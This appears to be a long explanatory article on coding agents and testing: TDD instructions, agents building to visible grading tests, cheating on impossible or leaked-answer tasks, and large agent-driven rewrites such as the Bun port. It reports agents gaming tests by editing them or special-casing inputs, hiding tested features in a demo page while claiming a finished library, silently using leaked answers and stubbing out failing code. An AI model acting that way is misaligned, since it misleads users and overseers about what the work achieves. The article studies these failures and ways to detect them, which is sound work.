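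The experiment does show that you can learn little from the number of tests. On the small task, the TDD programs had 20 and 21 tests and the others had 58 and 61, yet the TDD programs had slightly higher mutation scores. In Luu's trial, the same kind of instruction doubled the number of tests. The instruction didn't clearly improve the software in either case.

### Instructions and regressions

TDD might still help an agent avoid breaking things that already work. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using a fairly small model that runs on an ordinary computer. One set-up added TDD instructions. Another added the instructions and a map linking each source file to the tests most likely to be affected by a change to it. After editing a file, the agent could look it up in the map and run those tests before submitting its patch.

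| Set-up | Tasks solved | Pass-to-pass tests broken | Patches that broke at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 31% | 6.08% | 30.2% |
| TDD instructions | 31% | 9.94% | 33.3% |
| TDD instructions and map | 29% | 1.82% | 33.3% |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to know which tests to check more than it needs to know how to do TDD. They suggest that the long instructions used up space the small model needed for the code and encouraged it to attempt larger changes.

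Patches for two Django tasks account for most of the difference. With TDD instructions, the agent broke 799 tests, 237 more than without them. Its patches for those two tasks broke all 251 of their existing tests, while the agent without TDD instructions submitted no patch for either task. If those two tasks are left out, the share of tests broken with TDD instructions falls from 9.94% to about 7.0%, not far above the baseline of 6.08%.

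The map's advantage also comes mostly from a single task. The map cut the number of broken tests by 407, from 562 to 155, but 310 of those were in that one task. There, the agent with TDD instructions and no map did even better, breaking only 4 tests. The share of patches that caused at least one regression hardly differed between the three set-ups. Telling an agent which tests to run is a sensible precaution that takes little effort, but we can't tell from this experiment how much it helps, especially with a stronger model.

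### Asking for tests, or forbidding them

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied stronger models on all 500 Verified tasks. By default, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The researchers then told two models to write at least one new test file and told two others not to write any.

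| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in text read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged because it newly solved 27 tasks and no longer solved 27 others, but repeated runs of the same agent also differ. With one run per task, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. For Kimi, the results are consistent with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Both models that were told to stop writing tests solved slightly fewer tasks, so their tests may have helped a little.

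The instructions covered whether to write tests, not whether to write them first, and every agent could still run the project's existing tests, so the study evaluates only one part of TDD. The test files that agents wrote contained far more statements that print a value than statements that check one. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about four print statements for every check. Printing a value helps an agent understand what the code does, but unlike a check, a print statement doesn't fail when the value is wrong.

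### Why the agent's own tests help so little

An agent that writes both the test and the code may make the same mistake in each. One of Böckeler's TDD programs added a headcount to a dollar total, and its test required that wrong total. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) compares this to a common-mode failure in engineering, where two parts that should back each other up fail together because they share a flaw. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent hasn't picked up the misunderstanding from the first one's code or notes. Even then, two copies of the same model may misread the request in the same way.

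*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured part of this effect, using faulty solutions to short programming problems from five mostly inexpensive models. It selected faults that were fairly hard to detect. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before the code. Asking the model to reason step by step made no difference.

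This is the best evidence for writing tests first, and it supports one of the traditional arguments for TDD. But the tests written first still missed three quarters of the faults. Writing tests first can't help if the agent misunderstood the request before it wrote anything. Wang and colleagues studied agents extending their own code and found that only 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests.

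Tests can also reject correct code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from a specification alone, and only 30% to 56% of these suites accepted a correct program written by a person. A single bad test makes a whole suite fail, so most of the individual tests may have been fine. But an agent that follows TDD faithfully will change its code until the bad test passes too. TDFlow's agents could not correct a test once they had begun the repair, and Han and colleagues give this as the main reason TDFlow did worse with tests it wrote itself.

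Böckeler's experiment suggests another explanation, that the first test can determine the design too early. In Opus's comparison of the working logs, agents without TDD planned the data types, unusual cases and overall structure before writing anything. Agents with TDD made many small decisions and rarely revisited them, so their programs tended to keep the structure that suited the first test. These agents also left out behaviour they hadn't thought to test. In one round, both TDD programs crashed on badly formed input instead of reporting an error.

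Opus knew which logs came from which method when it proposed this, and it had few logs to compare. Böckeler later strengthened the instructions on design and tidying up. Of the next two TDD programs, one ranked first and the other last. A reader suggested a related idea to Luu, that programmers who haven't written the code yet test the easy cases because they don't know which ones will be difficult. But agents in one of Luu's conditions that didn't involve TDD also tested with four identical streams, so writing tests first doesn't seem to be the only reason agents choose poor test inputs.

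These experiments may also have hardly tested TDD. Luu saw only a few runs with the small, repeated steps that the method calls for. In Böckeler's sessions, agents sometimes skipped the failing test, or wrote so much code at once that the next test passed immediately. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that written instructions don't guarantee that an agent will follow them.

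For someone deciding whether to type "use TDD", what matters is how agents respond to that instruction, though TDD itself may deserve a better trial. There is also slight evidence that following the instruction more closely wouldn't help. In one of Luu's conditions, agents could read a popular file of testing advice that includes TDD. The 16 agents that read it late or not at all each produced a fully correct program, while those that read it earlier did worse. The agents chose when to read the file, so the difference may have another cause.

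### The case for TDD with a person involved

Many experienced programmers still recommend TDD for agents. Willison (2026), in *Red/green TDD*, calls the instruction to use TDD a concise way to get better results. *Fragments* (2026) reports on a retreat for software practitioners, where "TDD as the strongest form of prompt engineering" was among the ideas considered ready for wider discussion. These are opinions rather than measurements, but practitioners may see benefits that a trial of one-off programs would miss, such as a test suite that catches regressions months later.

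The strongest argument concerns tests that a person reads before the agent writes the code. Suppose someone asks for the `parse_duration` function from the earlier example and doesn't say what should happen to a number without a unit. The agent assumes that it means minutes and writes this test:

`assert parse_duration("90") == 90`

The user may see at once that the function should reject "90", because some customers will mean seconds. The user can quickly correct the test, and the agent then builds the right thing. Without the test, the assumption that "90" is valid would be in the finished code, where the user might never notice it. However carefully the agent follows the steps, it can't make this correction alone, because it doesn't know what the user knows about the customers.

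Liang and colleagues cite some evidence that this works. In TiCoder, a 2024 system, a model proposes tests to clarify the request, and the user confirms them before the model writes the code. Within five such exchanges, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose by 46 percentage points. Models were weaker then, so the gain might be smaller today, but the user's answers would still add information that the request lacked. Luu and Böckeler let the agent work alone, so their results aren't evidence against this use of TDD.

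Böckeler has stopped telling her agents to write tests first. She monitors the quality of their tests with mutation testing, and she is trying a tool that displays an application's behaviour as readable scenarios. After she checks and approves a scenario, the tool prompts her to approve it again if the behaviour changes.

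## What happens when an agent can run the grading tests as it works?

A pass on a hidden test is also evidence about similar behaviour that nobody tested, as with the hidden test on "20m". It is much weaker evidence when the agent can run the tests and keep working until they pass. Suppose a request implies ten behaviours and the tests check six of them. The agent will finish with six out of six, but those six are no longer a sample of its work, so we learn almost nothing about the other four.

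When an agent can run the grading tests as it works, passing them becomes its target. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Even without cheating, the agent has little reason to work on behaviour the tests don't cover, because that work takes time, doesn't help it pass and may break a test that already passes.

### A library that nothing uses

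Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) describe a controlled experiment on this question at Microsoft in *Building to the Test*. They asked two coding agents to rebuild the data table from Fluent UI, the company's collection of ready-made parts for web pages. The original uses the React framework, and the new version had to use Angular. The table has about 5,800 lines of code and lets people sort and select rows, resize columns and move between cells with the arrow keys. The agents could read all of that code, so they didn't have to guess what the new version should do. The instructions asked for a reusable library, with separate parts that other programmers can build into their own applications.

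The grading suite's 222 tests operate the table in a real browser. One test clicks the same column heading twice and checks that the rows are in descending order. A browser can't display a library by itself, so the tests need a demo page that uses it. The original table passes all 222 tests, so a faithful copy would too.

The researchers compared three conditions:

- **No tests.** The agent checks its work against the original in whatever way it likes and stops when it believes it has finished.
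- **Tests with a warning.** The agent can run the suite as often as it wants, but sees only each test's name and whether it passed. The instructions call the suite "a development aid, not … the goal".
- **Tests without the warning.** The instructions drop that phrase and some other guidance. The agent may stop when the tests pass and it has covered what the task requires.

Both agents used GitHub's Copilot CLI, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. Each did the task three times under each condition, for a total of 18 runs. The researchers then read the code for selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation, and noted whether the demo page called the library for each feature or contained its own version.

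| Condition | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Parts missing from the library or unused by the demo, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No tests | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with a warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with a warning | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests without the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Tests without the warning | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

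Without the grading tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries, with between 33 and 74 of the 222 tested behaviours missing or wrong. The agents' own tests checked pieces of code separately and never operated the table as a user would. One Claude agent, whose library failed 33 of the grading tests, had considered a browser test but decided that its existing tests were enough.

Of the 12 runs with access to the tests, 11 scored 221 or 222. In the other run, a GPT agent scored 161, similar to the agents that had no tests. It opened the test tool's help page once, never ran the suite and stopped after about nine minutes.

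In 7 of the 12 runs, however, at least one tested part worked only because the agent had written it into the demo page. Of the 20 such parts, 12 had a version in the library that the demo never called, and 8 had no working version there. One GPT agent scored 221 with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, but said in its closing message that it had built reusable table parts.

Access to the tests doesn't always lead to this outcome. Four Claude runs reached 222 with the library fully in use, the best results in the study. The tests plainly helped those agents find behaviours they would otherwise have missed, although Claude's runs also took much longer, at 65 to 221 minutes with the tests compared with 17 to 27 minutes without them.

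Even these four runs lacked two things that all three Claude agents without the test suite had included: the file a programmer needs to publish an Angular library, and 10 or 11 files of their own tests. None of the six Claude agents with access to the suite included either.

### Switching the library off

Someone reading unfamiliar code can easily miss a connection, so Ma and colleagues checked their reading with an ablation, which disables one component to see what depends on it. They took two runs that had each scored 222 and passed all 29 column-resizing tests. In each library, they replaced the function that changes a column's width with one that does nothing, left the demo page unchanged, and reran the 29 tests.

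Disabling Claude's library in this way made 12 of the 29 tests fail. All 29 still passed with GPT's library disabled, because GPT's demo page had its own resizing function and the tests never ran the one in the library.

This is a form of mutation testing with one very large mutant. The researchers repeated it for all 12 library parts that they had marked as unused from their reading, and no test result changed. To check the method, they also disabled keyboard navigation in two libraries that the demo pages did use. The number of passing navigation tests fell from 34 to 19 in one and from 34 to 27 in the other.

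A programmer who installed GPT's library would therefore get resizing code that the browser tests had never run. That code might work, but Ma and colleagues didn't try it. The perfect score is no evidence either way, even though the agent's closing message mentions the library and the passing tests together.

### How far the experiment reaches

Ma and colleagues show that this can happen, but their study covers only one task, two agents and three repeats, and they leave open how common it is. It may be more likely with a table component than with most tasks, because the tests have to go through a demo page that the agent writes itself. If the tests had called the library directly, the agent could not have passed them without a library.

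The comparison with the no-test runs is also less reliable than it looks in the table. Those agents hadn't built a demo page that the tests could operate, so the researchers wrote one for each library. They wrote each page to call the library, so none of these six demos could bypass it. One of the six runs, by Claude, produced a library with no arrow-key navigation, and the researchers still recorded no fault. The scores also depend on these pages. One page originally supplied some navigation that the library lacked, and correcting it lowered that run's score from 170 to 148.

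The effect of the warning is even less certain. Claude kept its library in use in all three runs with the warning and in one of three without it. But these are very few runs, and the instructions also differed in other ways. GPT built most of the table into its demo page in both runs where it had the warning and used the tests.

It is hard to say whether the agents did this knowingly. One GPT agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds deliberate. But several agents finished by describing a complete library that the code didn't contain, as if they had lost track of what they had built. Ma and colleagues don't call it cheating, because the agents could not read the tests and the behaviour they produced, such as sorting the table on the demo page, was real.

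### When the only way to pass is to break the rules

Cheating on tests means passing them by a method that the instructions or the purpose of the task rule out. For instance, an agent might change the tests, or write code that recognises a tested input and returns the expected answer. On an ordinary task, cheating can be difficult to tell from a clumsy but honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that can't be passed honestly.

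The researchers took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and had a model alter the tests to contradict the written request. For `parse_duration`, an altered test might check that "45m" gives 46. One version of each task changed a single expected answer. The other kept the correct test and added a contradictory copy, so that no ordinary function could satisfy both. Agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions. The instructions told them to follow the request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore violates the instructions, so the right score is zero. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also confirmed that the real fix failed the altered tests.

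GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with a contradictory copy. It passed only 2.9% of the short problems with one changed answer. More capable models generally cheated more, although two newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

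These rates don't measure how often the same agents would cheat when an honest solution exists. Han and colleagues, for example, found 7 cases of test hacking in 800 runs of TDFlow, whose patch writer can't edit files directly. A programmer who finds that a test and a bug report disagree may have good reason to trust the test. Models may have learned to trust the test during training, since hidden tests in SWE-Gym often require details that the issue leaves out. But in ImpossibleBench the agents were told in advance how to handle such conflicts, and they often disobeyed.

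### Rates from 2026

Those models are all old now. Published rates for newer models range from below 0.1% to 70%, mainly because the rates measure different things.

Anthropic gave its models impossible coding problems again in April 2026. According to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the company's results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them and the older Claude Opus 4.6 on 45.0%. Telling the models not to cheat lowered the rates to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

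The lowest figures come from training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports how often the model tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. In a large group of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward this way in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts were far more common. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, another Claude model flagged them in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 at the low end. Anthropic cautions that whether an attempt is bad often depends on context.

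In a test described in the same document, Anthropic left the solution to a coding task somewhere in the agent's files, for example in an earlier change that someone had reversed. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer in 70.1% of cases without telling the user. A copied answer doesn't show an evaluator whether the agent could have written the fix itself, although a user who just wants the bug fixed might not mind where it came from.

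Outside evaluators have found cheating on long tasks in particular. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR reports cheating in 16% or more of the apparently successful runs on tasks that take people over eight hours. Because this figure is a share of apparent successes rather than of all runs, it directly affects how far a pass can be trusted.

METR later found an even higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Luu used. The rate was the highest for any publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR also tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs with cheating. METR considered none of them reliable.

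The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often in its cybersecurity evaluations, where models must find a hidden string of characters without breaking stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time, and concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this conclusion. It found that training models to reason through reinforcement learning made the behaviour substantially more common. All the leading models it tested showed the behaviour, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often.

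Training can also reduce related behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that, in an evaluation with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. That evaluation measures whether a model stays within the limits of its task, so it doesn't show how Astra behaves when a test is wrong.

### Keeping tests and answers out of reach

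An agent can't edit or special-case a test that it can't see. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks. This prevented cheating well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, and less well for models that wrote special cases into their code.

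Benchmarks need to protect their answers as well as their tests. Cursor, a company that makes its own coding model, compared a standard harness with a strict one designed to keep known fixes away from the agent. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the benchmark that covers several programming languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% in the standard harness and 82.0% in the strict one. If the strict harness also blocked legitimate help, such as online documentation, that may explain some of the nine-point difference.

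Newer benchmarks include these precautions. *sudo L7* (November 2026) gives the agent the starting code but no earlier project history, and limits its network access to the model it runs on. The benchmark adds the grading criteria to the workspace only after the agent has finished. The grader then sees the test results alongside the agent's changes, so it can tell whether the agent passed by rewriting the tests.

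Hidden tests, such as SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests, catch code that handles only the visible cases. They would not have caught the unused libraries in Ma and colleagues' study, because hidden browser tests would have run on the same demo page, where the table worked.

### Instructions and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues also measured what happens when the instructions change. All the results below come from tasks with contradictory tests.

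| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| A way to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
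| A way to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but it can't do both if a test is wrong. The strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was faulty, and not to write code to fit that test. The strictest instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the short problems. They made much less difference on SWE-bench, perhaps because the harness did not let the agent stop. The agent had to continue for a fixed number of turns, and it received another report of failing tests after each failed submission.

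Then the researchers gave the agent a phrase to submit if it found an error in the task, and the harness ended the run when the agent submitted it. This had a large effect on OpenAI's models and little on Claude Opus 4.1. The agents did only slightly worse on the original tasks. This is probably the easiest precaution available to anyone who sets an agent a goal and leaves it to run, because an agent that can only meet its goal or keep failing is in much the same position as one given an impossible task.

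Telling agents not to cheat still does not reliably stop them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, notes that agents sometimes cheat even when their written reasoning mentions the instruction not to.

### Checking the work itself

Asking the agent whether it cheated doesn't work well either. The models that AISI questioned didn't consistently admit to trying to cheat, and they described their attempts as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't discuss the cheating in their written reasoning.

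A separate model can examine what the agent did and judge whether it cheated. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three ways of detecting cheating on programming problems and found such a judge highly effective in clear cases, while extra hidden tests added very little. Cheating is harder to catch on more difficult tasks. The judges that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

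A judge that looks for cheating might also overlook an unused library, since the agent has broken no rule about the tests. To find that problem, someone has to check the thing the customer asked for. Ma and colleagues did this with the ablation and with a short script that counts how often the demo page calls each part of the library. Both methods take little effort once a person has worked out which parts matter and where they are.

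Evaluators could also write the demo page themselves, as the researchers had to do for the agents without tests. This took about 1,200 to 3,400 lines of code per library, partly because each agent had organised its library differently. Specifying more of the library's interface in advance would reduce the work. A customer can more simply install the library in a new, empty application. The single-file version that scored 221 would have failed this check because it had nothing to install.

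## Can agents build or rewrite whole programs by working towards a fixed target?

The median SWE-bench fix changes about 15 lines. In 2026, engineers used coding agents to produce programs of 100,000 to a million lines, and they steered those agents largely with tests. This is goal-directed iteration on a much bigger scale, with many agents repeating the same short loop:

1. Run the tests and save the failures.
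2. Pick a failure that no other agent is working on.
3. Find the cause and change the code.
4. Run the tests again, and keep the change if it fixes the failure and breaks nothing else.
5. Combine the change with the other agents' work and start again.

The result depends on the oracle, the means of checking whether the program behaves correctly. An oracle can be a test suite or an older program whose output the new one should match.

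Three of the largest projects in which agents built or rewrote a whole program date from 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes a February experiment in which 16 agents wrote a compiler from scratch. A compiler turns source code, here in the language C, into instructions that a processor can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. GitHub moved the harness behind Copilot, its coding agent, from TypeScript to Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

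| | Bun | C compiler | Copilot harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | about 1,009,000 added lines, replacing 535,000 lines of Zig | 100,000 lines | over 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | 2 weeks | about 14.5 weeks |
| AI cost | about $165,000 | just under $20,000 | about $120,000 |
| Human role | Sumner planned the port, watched the agents and corrected their instructions | Carlini built the harness and the tests, and the agents chose their own tasks | Toub drove the port, and teammates reviewed it |
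| Main checks | Bun's existing test suite | existing compiler test suites, open-source programs and another compiler | automated tests and human review |

All three cost between 15 and 20 cents per line. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), Toub estimates a year or two for a whole team, and he spent about three weeks of his own time.

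### Sharing out the failures

Carlini's agents divided the work using lock files. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, named after the task, to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software forced one to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes and removed the lock file, and a new session started.

Running a large suite after every change is slow, so Carlini added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent used the same sample on every run, so it could spot regressions exactly, but the samples differed between agents. If 16 agents each draw 10% of the tests independently, together they cover about 81% of the suite (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

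This worked while there were hundreds of separate failures to divide among the agents. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where the only result was whether the kernel started up. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a second oracle. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel still worked, the new compiler had handled its files well enough. If the kernel broke, the harness moved some of those files back to GCC and tried again. Halving the number of suspect files each time finds one bad file among a thousand in about ten builds. Agents that start from different selections can find different bugs. The agents still had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed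 together.

Sumner had up to 64 agents working on four copies of the codebase. Within about two minutes of the first full run, they were disrupting one another by setting aside or discarding uncommitted changes, so Sumner banned the commands that did this. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults in it without seeing the writer's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers caught bugs in code that compiled cleanly, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

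### Why Bun's target was informative

Bun already had a large test suite, written in TypeScript rather than Zig. The tests run Bun from the outside, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. On Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million individual checks. In the first run on Bun's automated test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 were failing, and a few days after that the suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked that the tests were really running.

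The agents could run these tests as they worked, which normally makes a pass weaker evidence. But a suite this large is much harder to pass with code that handles only the tested cases. The order of the work probably mattered too, because the agents translated all 1,448 Zig files, with reviewers checking the new code against the old, before they could run any tests. Behaviour that no test covered therefore had a good chance of being preserved. Microsoft's agents could also read the original code for their data table, but some of them put tested features in the demo page instead of the library.

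Bun's agents took shortcuts too. When Sumner told them to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also began writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions in the new Bun, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, a line that stops the program if something is false. Simplified, the Zig code was

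`assert(add_file() == expected)`

and the Rust code was

`debug_assert!(add_file() == expected)`

In Zig, the program calls `add_file` in every version. Rust removes the whole line, including the call, from the version that users install. The file was never added there, and the feature that updates a web page during development stopped working for some projects. The code still worked in the version that programmers use for debugging. A reviewer comparing the two lines could easily think the translation was exact.

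Another regression came from a temporary number that an agent never replaced. It cut the maximum number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the lower limit, though evidently nothing in the test suite did.

The C compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini tried, and it built a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. It also compiled large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. But it couldn't compile every project, so it wasn't a replacement for GCC. Its code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs was over 60 kilobytes, above the 32-kilobyte limit, so it used GCC for that stage. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy.

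Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added an automated check to block changes that broke existing code, but new features and fixes still often caused regressions. A high pass rate on existing test suites was therefore a poor guide to how easily the agents could keep improving the compiler.

GitHub took a more gradual approach. Engineer's Codex reports that the team ported the harness in the main codebase, one component per pull request, and shipped 135 releases along the way. Faults in a new component could therefore show up in use before the whole port was finished. Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss an old program's undocumented behaviour.

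### Comparing the old program with the new one

An existing program can supply the right answer for any input, including inputs that no test covers. A developer quoted by Willison (2026) used an existing program this way when porting part of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. This part reads JavaScript code, builds a tree that represents its structure, and turns the tree into simple instructions. The developer required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical trees and instructions.

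The port took about two weeks and came to 25,000 lines, and the developer reports no regressions. The developer supervised the agents much more closely than in the Bun project, choosing what to port and in what order, and guiding them with hundreds of small prompts. Comparing the trees as well as the final instructions helps show where a mistake began.

Exact matching doesn't suit every program. Two correct scientific programs may differ in the last decimal place because they add the same numbers in a different order. A code-modernisation plugin for Claude Code can therefore allow a stated margin of error in the comparison. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes how the plugin also generates unusual inputs and checks the tests with a form of mutation testing. It can report that the match is only partly proven and list what is missing.

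The old program may also be wrong. Bun's port copied an off-by-one error from the Zig code, and the lower filename limit then made that error possible to trigger. The Rust version also failed one test because it worked better than the original. The test required Bun to report an error, rather than crash, on a file with 25,000 nested tables, but the Rust version used less memory for each level of nesting and read the file successfully.

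### Starting from a written description

A new program usually has no older version to compare it with. In early 2026, Lu and colleagues tested six coding agents on ProjDevBench, where agents build whole programs from written descriptions, and reported an overall acceptance rate of 27.38%. The agents usually managed basic features but had trouble with complex designs, efficient algorithms and memory management. The leading models have since changed, so these results are more useful as a record of what was difficult than as an estimate of what agents can do now.

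The feedback in ProjDevBench is also much less detailed than it was for Bun. A "wrong answer" verdict from the online judge shows that something is wrong, but not which requirement the agent misunderstood. Bun's agents had thousands of named tests, an error report for each failure, and the original code to consult.

E2EDevBench, a benchmark from late 2025, found that agents building whole programs met only about half of the requirements, mainly because they omitted requirements and didn't check their own work well enough. These problems can reinforce each other, because an agent that overlooks a requirement won't write a test for it either. Agents in Luu's Zstd trial chose tests that couldn't expose their mistakes, even though they had a detailed specification.

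The C compiler falls between a port and a new program. The agents had no old code to translate and no internet access, but people had already spent decades deciding what a C compiler should do and writing tests for it. Few new programs start with so much help. Engineer's Codex points out that many questions about a new product, such as how its interface should feel, have no answer that a test could check in advance.

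Even when a program has a clear purpose, its owner may not know how well it works. Willison (2026) asked Claude Code to add SPARQL, a language for searching linked data, to the database SQLite. The agents worked for over 12 hours and produced what appears to be a full implementation. Willison found it impractical to review the code, and wondered how valuable it was if he didn't have time to understand what it could do.

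### When the target is a speed

A goal can also be a number to improve, such as a program's running time. The usual measure is

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{\text{old running time}}{\text{new running time}}$$

If the running time falls from 12 seconds to 4, the speed-up is 3. Code can also run faster by skipping required work, so the grading software runs correctness tests on the optimised code and counts the speed-up only if they all pass.

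Claude had written a C function that turns text such as "-$1,234.56" into a number, but two Rust versions were faster on mixed data. Willison then set Claude the target of writing C code that would match or beat their speed. The times below are in nanoseconds per row, measured across two million rows.

| Data | First C version | New C version | Faster Rust version | Speed-up of the C code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
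| Mixed | 67 | 19 | 41 | 3.5 |
| Whole numbers | 25 | 16 | 32 | 1.6 |
| Decimals | 106 | 18 | 47 | 5.9 |

The new code was faster than both Rust versions on every kind of data. A function like this can be fast and still round a rare number wrongly, so the correctness tests need awkward inputs as well as typical ones.

The three speed-ups also need combining into one score. The large gain on decimals pulls their ordinary average up to 3.7. The harmonic mean, which is three divided by the sum of 1/speed-up, puts more weight on the smallest gain and gives 2.7. GSO, a 2025 benchmark of 102 optimisation tasks, uses the harmonic mean. It counts a task as solved if the agent's code passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up. Agents solved under 5% of the tasks when GSO came out, but none of the models behind this section's large projects existed then.

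In a large project, the speed target may simply be that the new program must not be slower than the old one. The unsigned analysis *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* traced Bun's public record of changes and found a branch devoted to this goal. Whenever automated checks reported a slowdown, agents worked on fixing it, and their fixes were merged into the main port 19 times. By Sumner's own measurements, the finished version was 2% to 5% faster than the old one. Measuring differences that small requires repeated runs, because a program's running time varies from run to run.

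GitHub's gains were far larger. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reports that the new harness ran 3 to 6 times faster as a separate program in GitHub's benchmarks, and 6 to 21 times faster when built into another program. Much of the speedup may come from the change of language and design, so it is weak evidence of how well agents optimise code in general. Carlini assigned one agent to make the C compiler's output run faster, but even with every optimisation switched on, the compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC did with none.

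### Reports from interested parties

All the detailed accounts come from people with a stake in the result. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model that did the port, and both Sumner and Carlini work there. GitHub used its own coding agent for its rewrite. Companies also have little reason to publicise rewrites they abandoned. These projects therefore show that agents can do such work, but not how often they succeed.

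Carlini's account is less open to this objection than most, because it includes failures. Earlier Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 was the first to manage that. Carlini also published the code, so outsiders could judge it. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the compiler and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026).

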